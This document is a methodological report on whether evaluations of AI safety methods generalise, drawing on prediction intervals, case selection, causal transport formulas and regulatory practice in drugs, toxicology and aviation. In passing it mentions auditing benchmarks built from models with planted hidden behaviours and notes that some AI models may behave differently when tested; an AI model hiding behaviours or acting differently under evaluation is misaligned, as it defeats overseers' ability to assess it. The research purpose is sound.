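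Even so, a rough prediction interval can correct a misleading average. Mátrai and colleagues re-analysed seven trials of a drug for depression. On a 60-point scale, patients who took the drug improved on average by 3.6 points more than those who took a placebo (confidence interval 2.2 to 5.0). Their widest prediction interval ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.9 points worse, so in some similar groups of patients the drug might do nothing or even slight harm.

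None of these calculations corrects for volunteering. If the six companies volunteered, the interval is at best a prediction for the next volunteer.

### Why more test inputs hardly help

Collecting more test inputs at a participating company is often much easier than recruiting another company. But extra inputs only make the estimate of each company's own detection rate more precise. They reduce the standard error slightly and leave the between-case variance unchanged, because that variance reflects real differences between companies.

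The table shows the half-width of the prediction interval on the original scale, assuming a between-case standard deviation of 6 points throughout:

| Use cases | Unfamiliar inputs per use case | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | ± 18.3 points |
| 6 | 10,000 | ± 18.0 points |
| 12 | 100 | ± 14.0 points |
| 30 | 100 | ± 12.5 points |
| Unlimited | Any number | ± 11.8 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many inputs narrows the interval by 0.3 points, while doubling the number of use cases narrows it by more than 4. Even with an unlimited number of use cases, the interval would still be almost 12 points wide. The group could narrow it further only by making the monitor more consistent or finding out which moderators cause the variation.

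Statistical techniques that reuse a test set have the same limit. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assess whether an AI system meets a company's requirements. The method uses bootstrapping. It draws a thousand samples from the test set, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. The paper applies the method to a system that estimates free space on the decks of oil platforms and another that detects credit card fraud.

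Bootstrapping gives a useful range for each system's own performance, but it only resamples the deck images in the test set, so the range doesn't account for platforms missing from that set. It also doesn't show whether the assessment method would suit a third company. For that question, Albertini and colleagues have two use cases and interviews with four experts, who generally liked the approach. The team sensibly chose two different domains to make the results more general, but even if the use cases had been drawn at random, two successes would give a lower bound of only 22% on the method's success rate.

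### Reasoning from why a method works

Engineers normally trust a new type of beam because they understand why it bears weight, not because they have tested it in a random sample of bridges. Robert Yin, a specialist in case studies, calls the equivalent in his field "analytic generalisation". In an extract published by BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, he says that investigators first show how their findings bear on a theory, and then use that theory to identify other situations in which similar events might occur.

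For example, DeepGini, the method for deciding which test inputs people should label first, relies on the theory that a network tends to spread its probabilities over several classes when it is about to make a mistake. The trials on handwritten digits fitted this theory. The theory implies that DeepGini should also work on text if the network is uncertain when it makes mistakes, and that it should work badly if the network is confidently wrong. An adopter can use a few hundred labelled inputs to check whether their network's mistakes come with uncertainty, which is much more useful than knowing that the method worked on digits.

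A theory of this kind should include the conditions that the method depends on, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls support factors. Smaller school classes, for example, can only help if a school has enough good teachers and rooms for the additional classes. A trial shows that a method worked with the support factors at the trial site, and researchers may not notice a factor that was always present.

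The hypothetical monitor can prevent an accident only if it flags the input, the alarm reaches someone, and that person has the time and authority to stop the machine. If the monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs but operators act on only half of the alarms, the factory responds to 45% of unfamiliar inputs. At a company that volunteered to test the monitor and has its developers on site, operators may act on nearly every alarm. The developers could then publish a correct detection rate that still misleads a factory where operators need a manager's permission to stop the line.

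A support factor is an extreme moderator, since the method doesn't work at all without it. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the written safety specification may be a support factor for the models on which a safety lead alone gave uneven results.

### Which cases test an explanation best?

With so few use cases, it matters a great deal which ones researchers choose. Seawright and Gerring, in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, argue that random sampling usually isn't viable for very small numbers, because a random handful can easily be unrepresentative. They discuss seven ways of choosing cases deliberately. Four of them are especially relevant to safety methods:

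| Choice | Example for the monitor | What the trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A factory with ordinary lamps, cameras and staff | Whether the monitor works for the reasons its developers give |
| Diverse | Factories at both ends of each suspected moderator | Whether the result holds across the range |
| Deviant | A factory where the monitor did much worse than expected | A moderator that nobody had thought of |
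| Most similar | Two factories that differ only in their lamps | How much the lamps matter |

Researchers can recognise a deviant case only after they have some results, so they have to keep disappointing results. If they quietly drop a use case when a tool fails on it, they lose the case they could have learned the most from.

*A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* uses simulations to compare nine ways of choosing cases. Random choice, diverse cases and "influential" cases, which have a large effect on the overall conclusion, generally did best. Because random choice did well when researchers could use it, Seawright and Gerring's advice is best understood as applying to very small numbers of cases. For safety methods, diverse cases are attractive because researchers can choose them without a complete list of applications, although companies still have to agree to take part.

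Researchers can also choose a case for its difficulty. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) calls a case "critical" if its result has implications for many others. In one example, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. It picked a workplace that followed every safety rule, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If solvents harmed people even there, they probably harmed people at less careful workplaces too.

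The same reasoning works in the other direction. The sociologist Robert Michels wanted to show that organisations tend to come under the control of a small elite, so he studied a grassroots organisation with strong democratic ideals, where this was least likely to happen. Finding an elite there supported his claim far better than finding one in an army would have. For a safety method, the equivalent is success in a use case where failure was most likely, such as a factory with poor lamps, dirty lenses and no machine learning specialist.

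Volunteered use cases tend to come from companies with favourable conditions, such as a clean archive, skilled engineers and help from the developers. Success under these conditions is expected and supports only a narrow claim, but failure is evidence against the method at other companies too. Industrial programmes therefore get much stronger evidence from their failures than from their successes, which is another reason to publish the failures.

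A single failure can also refute a universal claim. IRT SystemX described its methodology as applicable "to any business", and one business where it doesn't work would disprove that. Most recommendations are more modest, such as that a monitor usually works. One failure doesn't refute a claim like that, but it lowers the bound on how often the monitor works and gives researchers a deviant case to investigate.

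The main weakness of this approach is that researchers may misjudge which cases are hard. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study whether rational planning can withstand political power, because planning was unusually strong there. He expected that if planning lost in Aalborg, it would probably lose anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he found that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than its equivalents elsewhere, so planning's defeat in Aalborg didn't imply defeat in other cities. He had missed this because researchers had studied local planning much more than local power.

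This mistake would be easy to make with AI. In the runway study, the detector performed badly under medium defocus blur, but the monitor of image properties caught every one of its failures. The same monitor missed most failures under light frosted blur. A group that picked its "hard" use case by how badly the AI system performed could have picked one that was easy for the monitor.

### The transport formula

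Once researchers know a moderator, they can reweight a result for a new population, as in the example of the flickering lamps. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such an adjustment is correct. In their first example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by the size of this group in New York:

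**P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)**

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means someone applies the treatment, z is the age group, and Σ is the sum over all age groups. The asterisk marks New York. The first factor on the right comes from the trial and the second from a census, so nobody has to run a trial in New York.

Suppose a company tests a monitor for the cameras of its delivery vans. The monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs by day and 70% at night. In the trial, 80% of the unfamiliar inputs occurred by day, so the monitor detected 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% overall. A second company delivers mostly at night, when 60% of its unfamiliar inputs occur. There, the monitor should detect 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. The weights have to be shares of unfamiliar inputs rather than of driving hours, because the detection rate is a share of unfamiliar inputs.

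This prediction is wrong if it omits another moderator. Suppose that at night the monitor detects 80% of unfamiliar inputs on lit streets but only 40% on unlit roads. Three quarters of the night inputs in the trial came from lit streets, which produced the 70% night detection rate. The second company serves villages, where only a quarter of its night inputs come from lit streets. The monitor will therefore detect 50% of its night inputs and 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68% overall, not 80%. If nobody recorded the street lighting, nobody could detect this error from the trial data.

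A moderator can also mislead when it is only a proxy for the real one. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers recorded language skills, which are related to age, but not age itself. If New Yorkers acquire these skills earlier in life, people with the same skills will differ in age between the two cities and respond differently to the treatment. Clock time would cause the same problem for the delivery vans. A trial in June would test "6 to 9 in the evening" in daylight, and the second company might apply the result in December, when those hours are dark.

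The formula needs a further change if the method itself affects the moderator. Suppose the monitor works better with attentive operators, and a company surveys its operators before installing the monitor. A few weeks of false alarms may make them less attentive. The company should use weights that describe its operators after installation, which it can't observe in advance.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can't tell from data alone which adjustment is right, because two different causal stories can produce the same figures but call for different formulas. Researchers therefore have to draw a diagram of what affects what and mark every place where the two populations might differ. Each place they leave unmarked is an assumption that the populations are alike there, and without any such assumptions they can't apply a result from one population to the other.

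This is more demanding than listing "threats to validity", as many papers do, to warn that results may not hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A group that recommends its monitor for all driving systems has already assumed that nothing important differs between its use cases and those systems, and writing this assumption down would let others check it.

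A small set of use cases can rarely show which moderators matter. Cochrane's handbook mentions the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in a statistical model, and adds that even ten can be too few. Six factories are therefore too few to estimate the effect of lighting by comparing factories. According to the handbook, comparisons within a use case are more reliable, especially if several studies find the same result. If each factory tests the monitor under both steady and flickering lamps, the group gets six comparisons in which the cameras, staff and product stay the same.

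Even a perfect adjustment predicts an average, and individual cases can still differ from it. Tipton and Mamakos (2023), in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects*, divide the effect on any one unit into a part that measured moderators can predict and a part that they can't. Decision-makers usually want to know the effect in their own school or clinic, but most trials are designed to estimate an average. If lighting explained half of the between-case variance in the monitor's results, adjusting for it would reduce the standard deviation from 6 points to 4.2. A company that knew its own lighting would then have a better prediction, but not an exact one.

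### Does understanding the mechanism make sampling unnecessary?

Some researchers would go further and argue that anyone who understands why a method works does not need a representative sample. Flyvbjerg uses Galileo to make this case. Aristotle had taught that heavier objects fall faster, and Galileo challenged this with a thought experiment that required no random sample of objects or heights. He imagined tying two equal weights together. If Aristotle was right, the pair should fall faster than either weight alone because it weighs twice as much, which seemed absurd. Later experimenters did not use a random sample either. They dropped a piece of metal and a feather in a tube without air, and the two landed together.

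This argument is right for some claims about AI methods. For example, it follows from their formulas that DeepGini and the simpler score agree when there are only two classes, so testing this on more datasets would add nothing.

The feather experiment worked because the air pump removed the air, the only thing besides gravity that affected how fast the objects fell. In ordinary air, a feather falls much more slowly than a piece of metal. Someone predicting how long the objects in a particular warehouse take to fall needs Galileo's law and also the objects' shapes and weights, and has to look in the warehouse to find those out. Safety methods always operate alongside other influences, because nobody can remove the operators, the lighting and the production schedule from a factory.

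Explanations of why AI methods work have also been less reliable than Galileo's. Neuron coverage, honesty steering and the more elaborate way of prioritising test inputs all had a plausible rationale, but researchers found weaknesses in all three by trying them on other cases.

A better version of the argument is that understanding can reduce the number of trials. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a theory of how this works for aircraft software. Suppose that careful analysis gives certifiers a probability p that the software has no serious faults, and that faulty software would fail on any one flight with probability f. The chance of surviving n flights is then:

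**p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n**

The first term doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows. If p is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over hundreds of millions of flights. Test flights are needed only in case the analysis was wrong, so a modest number can support confidence in the first months of service. Each period without failures then supports a longer prediction.

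Suppose the monitor's developers have a good explanation of why it works, which makes them 50% confident that it works in every application. Suppose also that, if it doesn't, it works in half of them. After six successes in randomly drawn use cases, their confidence should rise to 98%, because six successes would be very unlikely if the monitor worked in only half. Together, the explanation and the trials support a much stronger conclusion than the 61% bound.

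Suppose instead that the monitor depends on clean cameras, and that every volunteer has them. The six trials will succeed whether or not the monitor works elsewhere, so the developers should still be only 50% confident. Rushby and colleagues' theory also assumes that the test flights are a fair sample of later flights. The starting figure needs a basis too, and one of their suggestions is to count how many earlier systems developed in the same way have never failed in service.

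Researchers who understand why a safety method works can check whether other companies meet the conditions it depends on, without running a trial at each one. For example, if they know that a factory monitor needs clean cameras and operators who are allowed to stop the line, they can survey several hundred companies about both. Companies that would never host a trial might still answer a short questionnaire.

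## How do regulators in other fields decide that evidence carries over?

Regulators of medicines, chemicals and aircraft routinely rely on evidence gathered in a different setting. They accept drug trials from other countries, or laboratory tests developed before anyone had studied the chemical being tested. AI researchers could borrow several of their procedures, although AI systems lack some of the features that make these procedures work.

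### Context of use

Drug companies depend on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect. If every company had to prove for itself that a biomarker works, they would spend a lot of money repeating each other's studies. A biomarker may be good enough for choosing which patients to enrol in a trial but not for deciding whether the drug works, so calling it "validated" wouldn't be enough to prevent the repeated studies.

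The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies a tool for a context of use, which is the exact purpose and conditions for which it accepts the tool. *Getting by with a Little Help from Their Friends* (Paul and Clements, 2017) explains that any company can then rely on the tool within that context, and neither the company nor the FDA's reviewers need to confirm its validity again. Companies that adopt an AI safety method have no comparable qualification to rely on.

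AIM-NASH, software built by the American company PathAI to help pathologists score liver biopsies, was the first AI tool that the FDA qualified. Trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease, depend on pathologists who grade fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring under a microscope, and who often disagree. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) document *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how the agency assessed the tool.

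PathAI discussed its plan with the agency in 2021. It set pass marks in advance and locked the model once the model had met them on biopsies kept out of training. For the later studies, two expert readers scored each biopsy and a third settled disagreements. The tool's scores for fat and scarring were at least as close to the experts' scores as those of pathologists working alone, and its scores were closer for inflammation and swollen cells, which people find hardest to grade. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* reports that the clinical validation used more than 1,400 biopsies from four international trials.

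The agency accepted the tool, but for a narrower purpose than PathAI had proposed. It added that a single central pathologist must accept or reject every score, and it named the scanner. The same kind of statement for the invented monitor might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Liver biopsy tool | Invented monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score four features of biopsies in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials | Flag unfamiliar images at indoor weld stations |
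| Role of people | One central pathologist accepts or rejects each score | A trained operator inspects each flagged weld and may stop the line |
| Equipment | One scanner model | Fixed cameras of a named type under steady lamps |
| Version | The locked version only | The version used in the trials |

Such a statement would make clear that six factory trials are not evidence about cars. It would also list the conditions that the operators of a new factory have to check before they rely on the result.

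FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for a company that wants to use an AI model in one drug programme without qualifying it for everyone. The company states the question the model will help answer, defines the context of use and assesses the risk. It then plans how to gather evidence, carries out the plan and reports the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, the company or FDA decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

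Risk depends on how much influence the model has on the decision and how harmful a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both influence and possible harm are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could hurt someone, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

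Riskier models need stricter pass marks and more detailed evidence. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example by coming from another trial or health care system. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. If the evidence is too weak, the company can gather more, add other safeguards, change the model, or narrow or abandon the context of use.

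Applied to safety methods, this would mean requiring more evidence for a monitor that is the only check on a weld than for one that backs up a human inspector. When a trial disappoints, it would often be sensible to narrow the claim as well. For example, a monitor that fails under flickering lamps can still be worth recommending to factories with steady lighting.

The FDA document is still not final. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it was uncertain how quickly the agency's AI plans would proceed because the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. In November, the FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

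Qualification has been slow even for ordinary biomarkers. *Data-Driven Insights*, an analysis by the American advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, counted only eight qualified biomarkers between 2007 and July 2025. Companies took a median of 31 months to develop a qualification plan, and FDA took a median of 14 months to review one, twice its target. FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*, so the pace may have improved a little. But an AI safety method that took four years to qualify could be obsolete by the time anyone was allowed to rely on it.

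### Reference chemicals and the applicability domain

The closest parallel to validating an AI safety method comes from toxicology, because toxicologists also validate methods, rather than evaluating a product as a drug trial does. Scientists who want to replace an animal test with a test on cells or proteins have to show that the new test will work on chemicals they haven't tried.

Most regulators in other fields follow the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It defines validation as establishing a method's reliability and relevance for a defined purpose. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, in the same laboratory and in others. It is relevant if its result is useful for the purpose, which includes being correct.

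The liver tool shows why both matter. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the software was perfectly reproducible, with an agreement score of 1, but its agreement with the experts' consensus was only 0.62 to 0.74. CEA-List's claim that AIMOS gives reproducible results is also about reliability, so it doesn't establish that those results are correct.

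Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, describes the usual steps for validating a test method. The developers optimise the method and write a detailed protocol. A few laboratories try the protocol in a preliminary study, and independent reviewers look at the results. Several laboratories then test the method more extensively, and a second review follows. If the method passes, the OECD can turn it into an official test guideline, and member countries accept each other's data from tests that follow the guideline.

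The laboratories test reference chemicals, whose hazards scientists know from earlier studies. The organisers choose them to cover different chemical classes and a range of potencies, from strong to harmless. They often hide the chemicals' names so that a laboratory can't adjust its work to the expected answer. The results also help to define the method's applicability domain, the chemicals for which it should give reliable results.

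One example is the direct peptide reactivity assay, which predicts whether a chemical can cause skin allergies by measuring how strongly it binds to two small protein fragments. According to the OECD guideline, the assay agreed with a mouse test on 80% of 157 chemicals. The guideline excludes metal compounds because metals react with proteins in a different way. This exclusion is based on how the test works, so it didn't require testing every metal.

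The 80% still depends on the chosen chemicals. The assay identified 88 of the 109 chemicals in the set that cause allergies and wrongly flagged 11 of the 48 that don't, so 89% of its positive results were correct. If only a fifth of the chemicals a company screens cause allergies, the same error rates would make only 47% of positive results correct. Organisers pick reference chemicals for coverage, not to match the proportions in any company's catalogue, so users have to redo this calculation with their own proportions.

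Another weakness is that the reference answers may be wrong. Mice don't always react as people do, so a new method could disagree with an animal test because the new method is better. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) listed a definition of "relevance beyond accuracy" among the priorities for revising the guidance.

Testing in several laboratories is expensive, but it finds problems that a method's inventors can't find alone. Harrill describes a test that used breast cancer cells to detect chemicals that act like oestrogen. An American study to validate the test cost more than $4 million and ended because a relatively minor difference in procedure kept the laboratories from reproducing each other's results.

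Most validation studies cost much less, about $300,000 to $500,000 on average, and some use only two or three laboratories. The revised guidance will include criteria for checking whether a method is ready before anyone pays for a large study. The revision should be complete in 2027, according to the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*.

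AI researchers already have something similar to reference chemicals. The 56 models in AuditBench each have a known hidden behaviour, and the researchers varied how they planted it. An auditing tool's applicability domain could then include models trained with documents but exclude models trained with conversations. For factory monitors, a reference set might consist of archived image streams and detectors with known faults.

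The more important practice to borrow is having people other than a method's inventors run it from written instructions. The trials by Kim and colleagues and by Borg and colleagues both relied on the methods' inventors. If three engineering teams who had never met the inventors got similar results on the same reference cases, that would be good evidence that the instructions contain everything an adopter needs. This comparison would cost far less than finding three new factories, but it would provide little evidence about how operators react to alarms.

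### Bridging from one population to another

In 1998 an international council of drug regulators and companies, now called ICH, agreed a guideline known as E5 so that a company that had tested a drug in Europe, for example, would not have to repeat all its trials to sell it in Japan. Repeating them would be slow and would expose more patients to experiments whose results are probably already known.

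Under E5, regulators in the new region first check that the foreign trials meet their own standards. They then consider whether the drug is sensitive to ethnic factors, which include diet and medical practice as well as genes and body weight. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if people break it down at very different speeds. If it isn't sensitive, the regulators can accept the foreign results without another trial.

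Otherwise, regulators can ask for a bridging study, which is a smaller trial in the new region, often comparing several doses. If patients there respond to each dose as patients in the large foreign trials did, regulators accept those trials. If the response is similar but occurs at a different dose, they can accept the trials and change the dose. The company needs new large trials only if the response is really different.

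For example, the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin reaches blood levels about twice as high in Asian patients as in white patients at the same dose. The American label therefore recommends a starting dose of 5 mg for Asian patients, while most others start on 10 or 20 mg. Regulators changed only the dose and still accepted the evidence that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks.

This example also shows the main weakness. "Asian" describes billions of people, and part of the difference comes from gene variants that only some of them have. Like language skills in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, ethnicity is a proxy for the real moderator. A doctor who knew the patient's genes could choose the dose better.

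For a safety method, the alarm threshold corresponds to the dose. Suppose the six factories measured how the monitor's detection rate rises with the amount of blur. A seventh factory could measure the same curve with a few hundred images. If the curves match, the seventh factory has a reason to trust the six factories' longer trials, including their results on how operators respond. If its curve has the same shape but is shifted, it can change the threshold and measure again. If the shape differs, it needs its own full evaluation.

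A small bridging study will miss small differences. With 100 images at a level of blur where the monitor detects 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The study also can't detect differences in anything it doesn't measure.

A later ICH guideline, E17, adopted in 2017, covers trials that recruit in several regions under one protocol. Researchers decide in advance which factors might change the effect, how many patients each region needs and how they will check whether the results are consistent across regions. Individual regions are often too small to show a difference reliably, but their data are comparable. The partners in Confiance.ai might have learned more about a tool by testing it on welds, aerial images and bottles at the same time under one agreed protocol.

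### Marking down indirect evidence

Sometimes nobody can run a bridging study, and a decision has to rest on evidence from a different population. Many medical organisations rate evidence with GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high. Reviewers then compare the patients, treatment, alternative treatment and outcomes in the trials with those in the question they want to answer. If one of these differs in a way that probably matters, they lower the rating by one level, or by two if the difference is serious.

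The GRADE handbook uses bird flu as an example. Good randomised trials had shown that antiviral drugs work against seasonal flu, but a panel had to give advice on treating bird flu, which might respond much less to the same drugs. The panel marked the evidence down by two levels, from high to low. It could still recommend the drugs, and readers could see from the rating how uncertain the evidence was.

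A rating of this kind depends on the question being asked, since the same trial can be direct evidence for one decision and indirect evidence for another. Khorsan and Crawford (2014), in *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*, quote an example about a blood pressure drug tested on patients aged 45 to 74. One doctor might apply the result only to patients in that age range, while another might apply it to all adults with the same condition.

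GRADE would work well for industrial use cases because it needs no new experiments. In one trial, for example, NeuralDE halved Air Liquide's counting error at night. This is direct evidence about counting bottles but only indirect evidence that the library makes critical systems safer, because a bottle yard differs from a railway or an aircraft, and a counting error differs from an accident. A reviewer might lower the rating by two levels. The trial of POLARIS with a client committed to AI ethics would lose at least one level as evidence about ordinary clients.

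The weakness is that reviewers have to judge which differences matter, and two careful reviewers can disagree. They also need information that researchers often leave out. Khorsan and Crawford cite a review of 29 trials of family programmes to prevent alcohol misuse among young people. The trials regularly reported details such as sex, ethnicity and family income, but didn't explain how these might affect the result. Reports of AI trials have a similar gap when they name the industry of each use case without explaining why it should matter.

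A lower rating also doesn't estimate how large the error is. If reviewers had marked down Opower's first ten trials, utilities would have known to be cautious, but not how far later savings would fall short.

### Credit for past operation

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers justify reusing a component by arguing that it is "proven in use". In aviation, the software guideline DO-178C lets applicants use service history as part of their evidence. The two have similar requirements: the new conditions must be close to the old ones, the component must not have changed in any way that matters, and somebody must have recorded failures reliably over a long enough period.

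The length follows from the same formula as the lower bound for use cases. To be 95% confident that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows why the conditions matter. Its engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Engineers had not protected one number in the program against growing too large for the space reserved for it, because they had reasoned, correctly, that this could not happen on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the number became too large. The main computer and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

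Statisticians have worked out how much confidence a good record can support. Once r flights have passed without failure, the formula from Rushby and colleagues for surviving a total of n flights becomes:

**[p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n] / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^r]**

Again, p is the probability that the software has no serious faults. Nobody knows f, the chance that faulty software fails on one flight, so Strigini and Povyakalo use whichever value of f gives the worst prediction. If p is 90% and 1,000 flights have gone well, the chance that the next 1,000 also go well is at least 97%. The chance that the next 9,000 all go well is at least 93%. The prediction can be extended as a fleet's record grows. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation can certify aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though one family of Airbus aircraft had made over 62 million flights.

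The record of r flights counts as evidence only while conditions stay the same. In a new environment, the software might meet inputs that trigger a fault that never appeared in the old one. In the worst case, certifiers can rely only on p, and only if the analysis behind p also covers the new conditions, which the analysis of the Ariane software did not.

Peter Bishop and Povyakalo studied the less extreme case in which the kinds of input stay the same but their proportions change. At worst, the monitor's miss rate rises by the same factor as the kind of input whose share grows most. Suppose the monitor's record shows that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 unfamiliar inputs, and that a tenth of those inputs came at night. At a new site, four tenths come at night. No kind of input is more than four times as common as before, so the monitor should miss fewer than 4 in 10,000. But if the new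 site has snow and the old ones never did, the factor is infinite and there is no bound. The bound therefore requires every kind of input at the new site to have occurred at the old ones, which is Allcott's condition of external overlap in a different form.

Reliable failure records are the hardest requirement for a monitor to meet. A driver notices when a brake fails, but when a monitor misses an unfamiliar input, often nothing happens and nobody reports it. If staff notice only one miss in ten, 30,000 inputs without a reported miss show only that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A company that wants credit for past operation would need to check a random sample of the inputs its monitor accepted.

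### Where the comparison fails

In all of these procedures, regulators assume that people will use the same thing they tested. A chemical stays the same, but companies may update an AI system every month. The EMA's opinion on the liver tool is valid only for the locked version. The agency has no procedure yet for amending a qualification, so applicants must document even minor changes in each application for a drug whose trials used the tool, and major changes may require a new qualification.

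Frequent updates limit how much evidence service history can provide. If a factory handles 1,000 unfamiliar inputs a month and installs a new detector every month, no version handles more than 1,000. Even a perfect record shows only that the version misses fewer than 3 in 1,000. Counting inputs from earlier versions would require an argument that the update made nothing worse, which is often what the company wanted the evidence to show.

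FDA's draft partly addresses how evidence carries over when an AI model used in drug manufacturing changes. The company plans in advance how it will track performance and what will trigger a new test. It can also agree with FDA which changes it may make without asking first. A similar plan for a safety method might require engineers to rerun the reference cases after every change to the detector and repeat the factory trial only if the results changed by more than a stated amount. This works if the reference cases can reveal the kinds of fault that updates introduce.

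It is hard to build a reference set that covers the ways an AI system can fail, because nobody has classified those failures as well as chemists have classified molecules. A toxicologist can say that a chemical belongs to a class that binds to skin proteins, and can pick reference chemicals from each class. AI researchers have rough categories such as blur, unusual objects and deception, but two inputs in the same category can affect a monitor very differently, as medium defocus blur and light frosted blur did in the runway study, so a reference set can cover every category and still miss an important failure. Unlike chemicals, some AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

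A context of use is difficult even to write for a general-purpose model, because people can ask the same model to summarise a medical report or plan a treatment. Regulators of products built with AI struggle to say what a company must test for the same reason. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is seeking comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices with generative AI.

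Governments keep inventories of the chemicals on the market, aviation authorities register aircraft, and health services know roughly how many patients have each disease, but there is no comparable list of AI applications. Developers can still define a safety method's applicability domain by features, such as fixed cameras and steady lamps, and an engineer can then check whether a particular factory falls inside it. But without some count of the applications that exist, nobody can tell how much of the target population the domain covers.

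## How can a representative set of use cases and test data be chosen?

A research group can start from the applications it wants to make a claim about, rather than from the companies that are easiest to recruit. It defines the target population, then lists the applications in it and the likely moderators. It then chooses use cases, samples inputs within each one, and withholds some use cases from the method's developers until they have finished their work. The group makes most of these decisions before the first test, when nobody knows which choices would make the method look better.

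### Naming the target and listing what is in it

"All visual inspection and driving systems" is too vague a group to choose from, because people could disagree about whether it includes a machine that sorts fruit. Suppose the group with the invented monitor settles on camera systems that inspect welds in European vehicle and machinery factories between 2027 and 2030. It can make a claim about driving systems later, with a separate list.

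Nobody has a complete list of such systems, but the group can compile a rough one from trade association members, camera manufacturers' customers and public factory registers. The group needs only a few facts about each factory, such as the type of camera, the lighting and whether anyone on site understands machine learning.

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many factories are missing from both. Suppose a trade association knows of 200 factories with such systems, a camera manufacturer knows of 150, and 60 are on both lists. The manufacturer knows 30% of the association's factories. If it also knows 30% of all factories, there are about 500. The two lists together contain 290, so about 210 are missing from both. Large factories are probably more likely to be on both lists, and if so, the true total is higher than 500.

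If the group can only list the members of one association, it can limit its claim to those members, and a factory manager can then tell whether the claim applies. Future systems can't be on any list, so the group has to say how it expects them to differ from current ones. For example, it might expect them to be used in smaller factories with fewer specialists.

### Naming the moderators

The group should name the likely moderators before testing, because a chance difference between a few use cases can easily look like a moderator's effect. It should also write down why each moderator would matter, in which direction and by how much. It can base these guesses on how the method works, on pilot trials or on comparisons within a single factory.

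In *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, Bouyamourn (2026) urges funders to state the main threats to external validity in advance, and to commit to collecting data on informative features of the sites before a study starts. This advice would suit industrial AI programmes, because their funders often know which kinds of company they hope will adopt the results.

### Coverage and the meaning of "similar"

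In 2013 the software researchers Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird proposed judging a sample of software projects by its coverage, the share of projects in the population that are similar to at least one project in the sample. If use cases are judged the same way, adding a second factory that is almost identical to the first does not increase coverage.

Suppose the group has three possible use cases, A, B and C, and wants to apply its results to five deployments of the monitor. For each combination, engineers estimate the largest difference in detection rate that they consider plausible, in percentage points:

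| Possible use case | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Deployment 4 | Deployment 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 59 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 45 |
| C | 20 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 56 |

A is the best choice if "similar" means a difference of at most 5 points, but the worst if it means at most 10. With the 5-point limit, A covers deployments 1 and 2, which are 40% of the population, while B and C cover 20% each. With the 10-point limit, A still covers 40%, but C covers 60% and B covers 80%.

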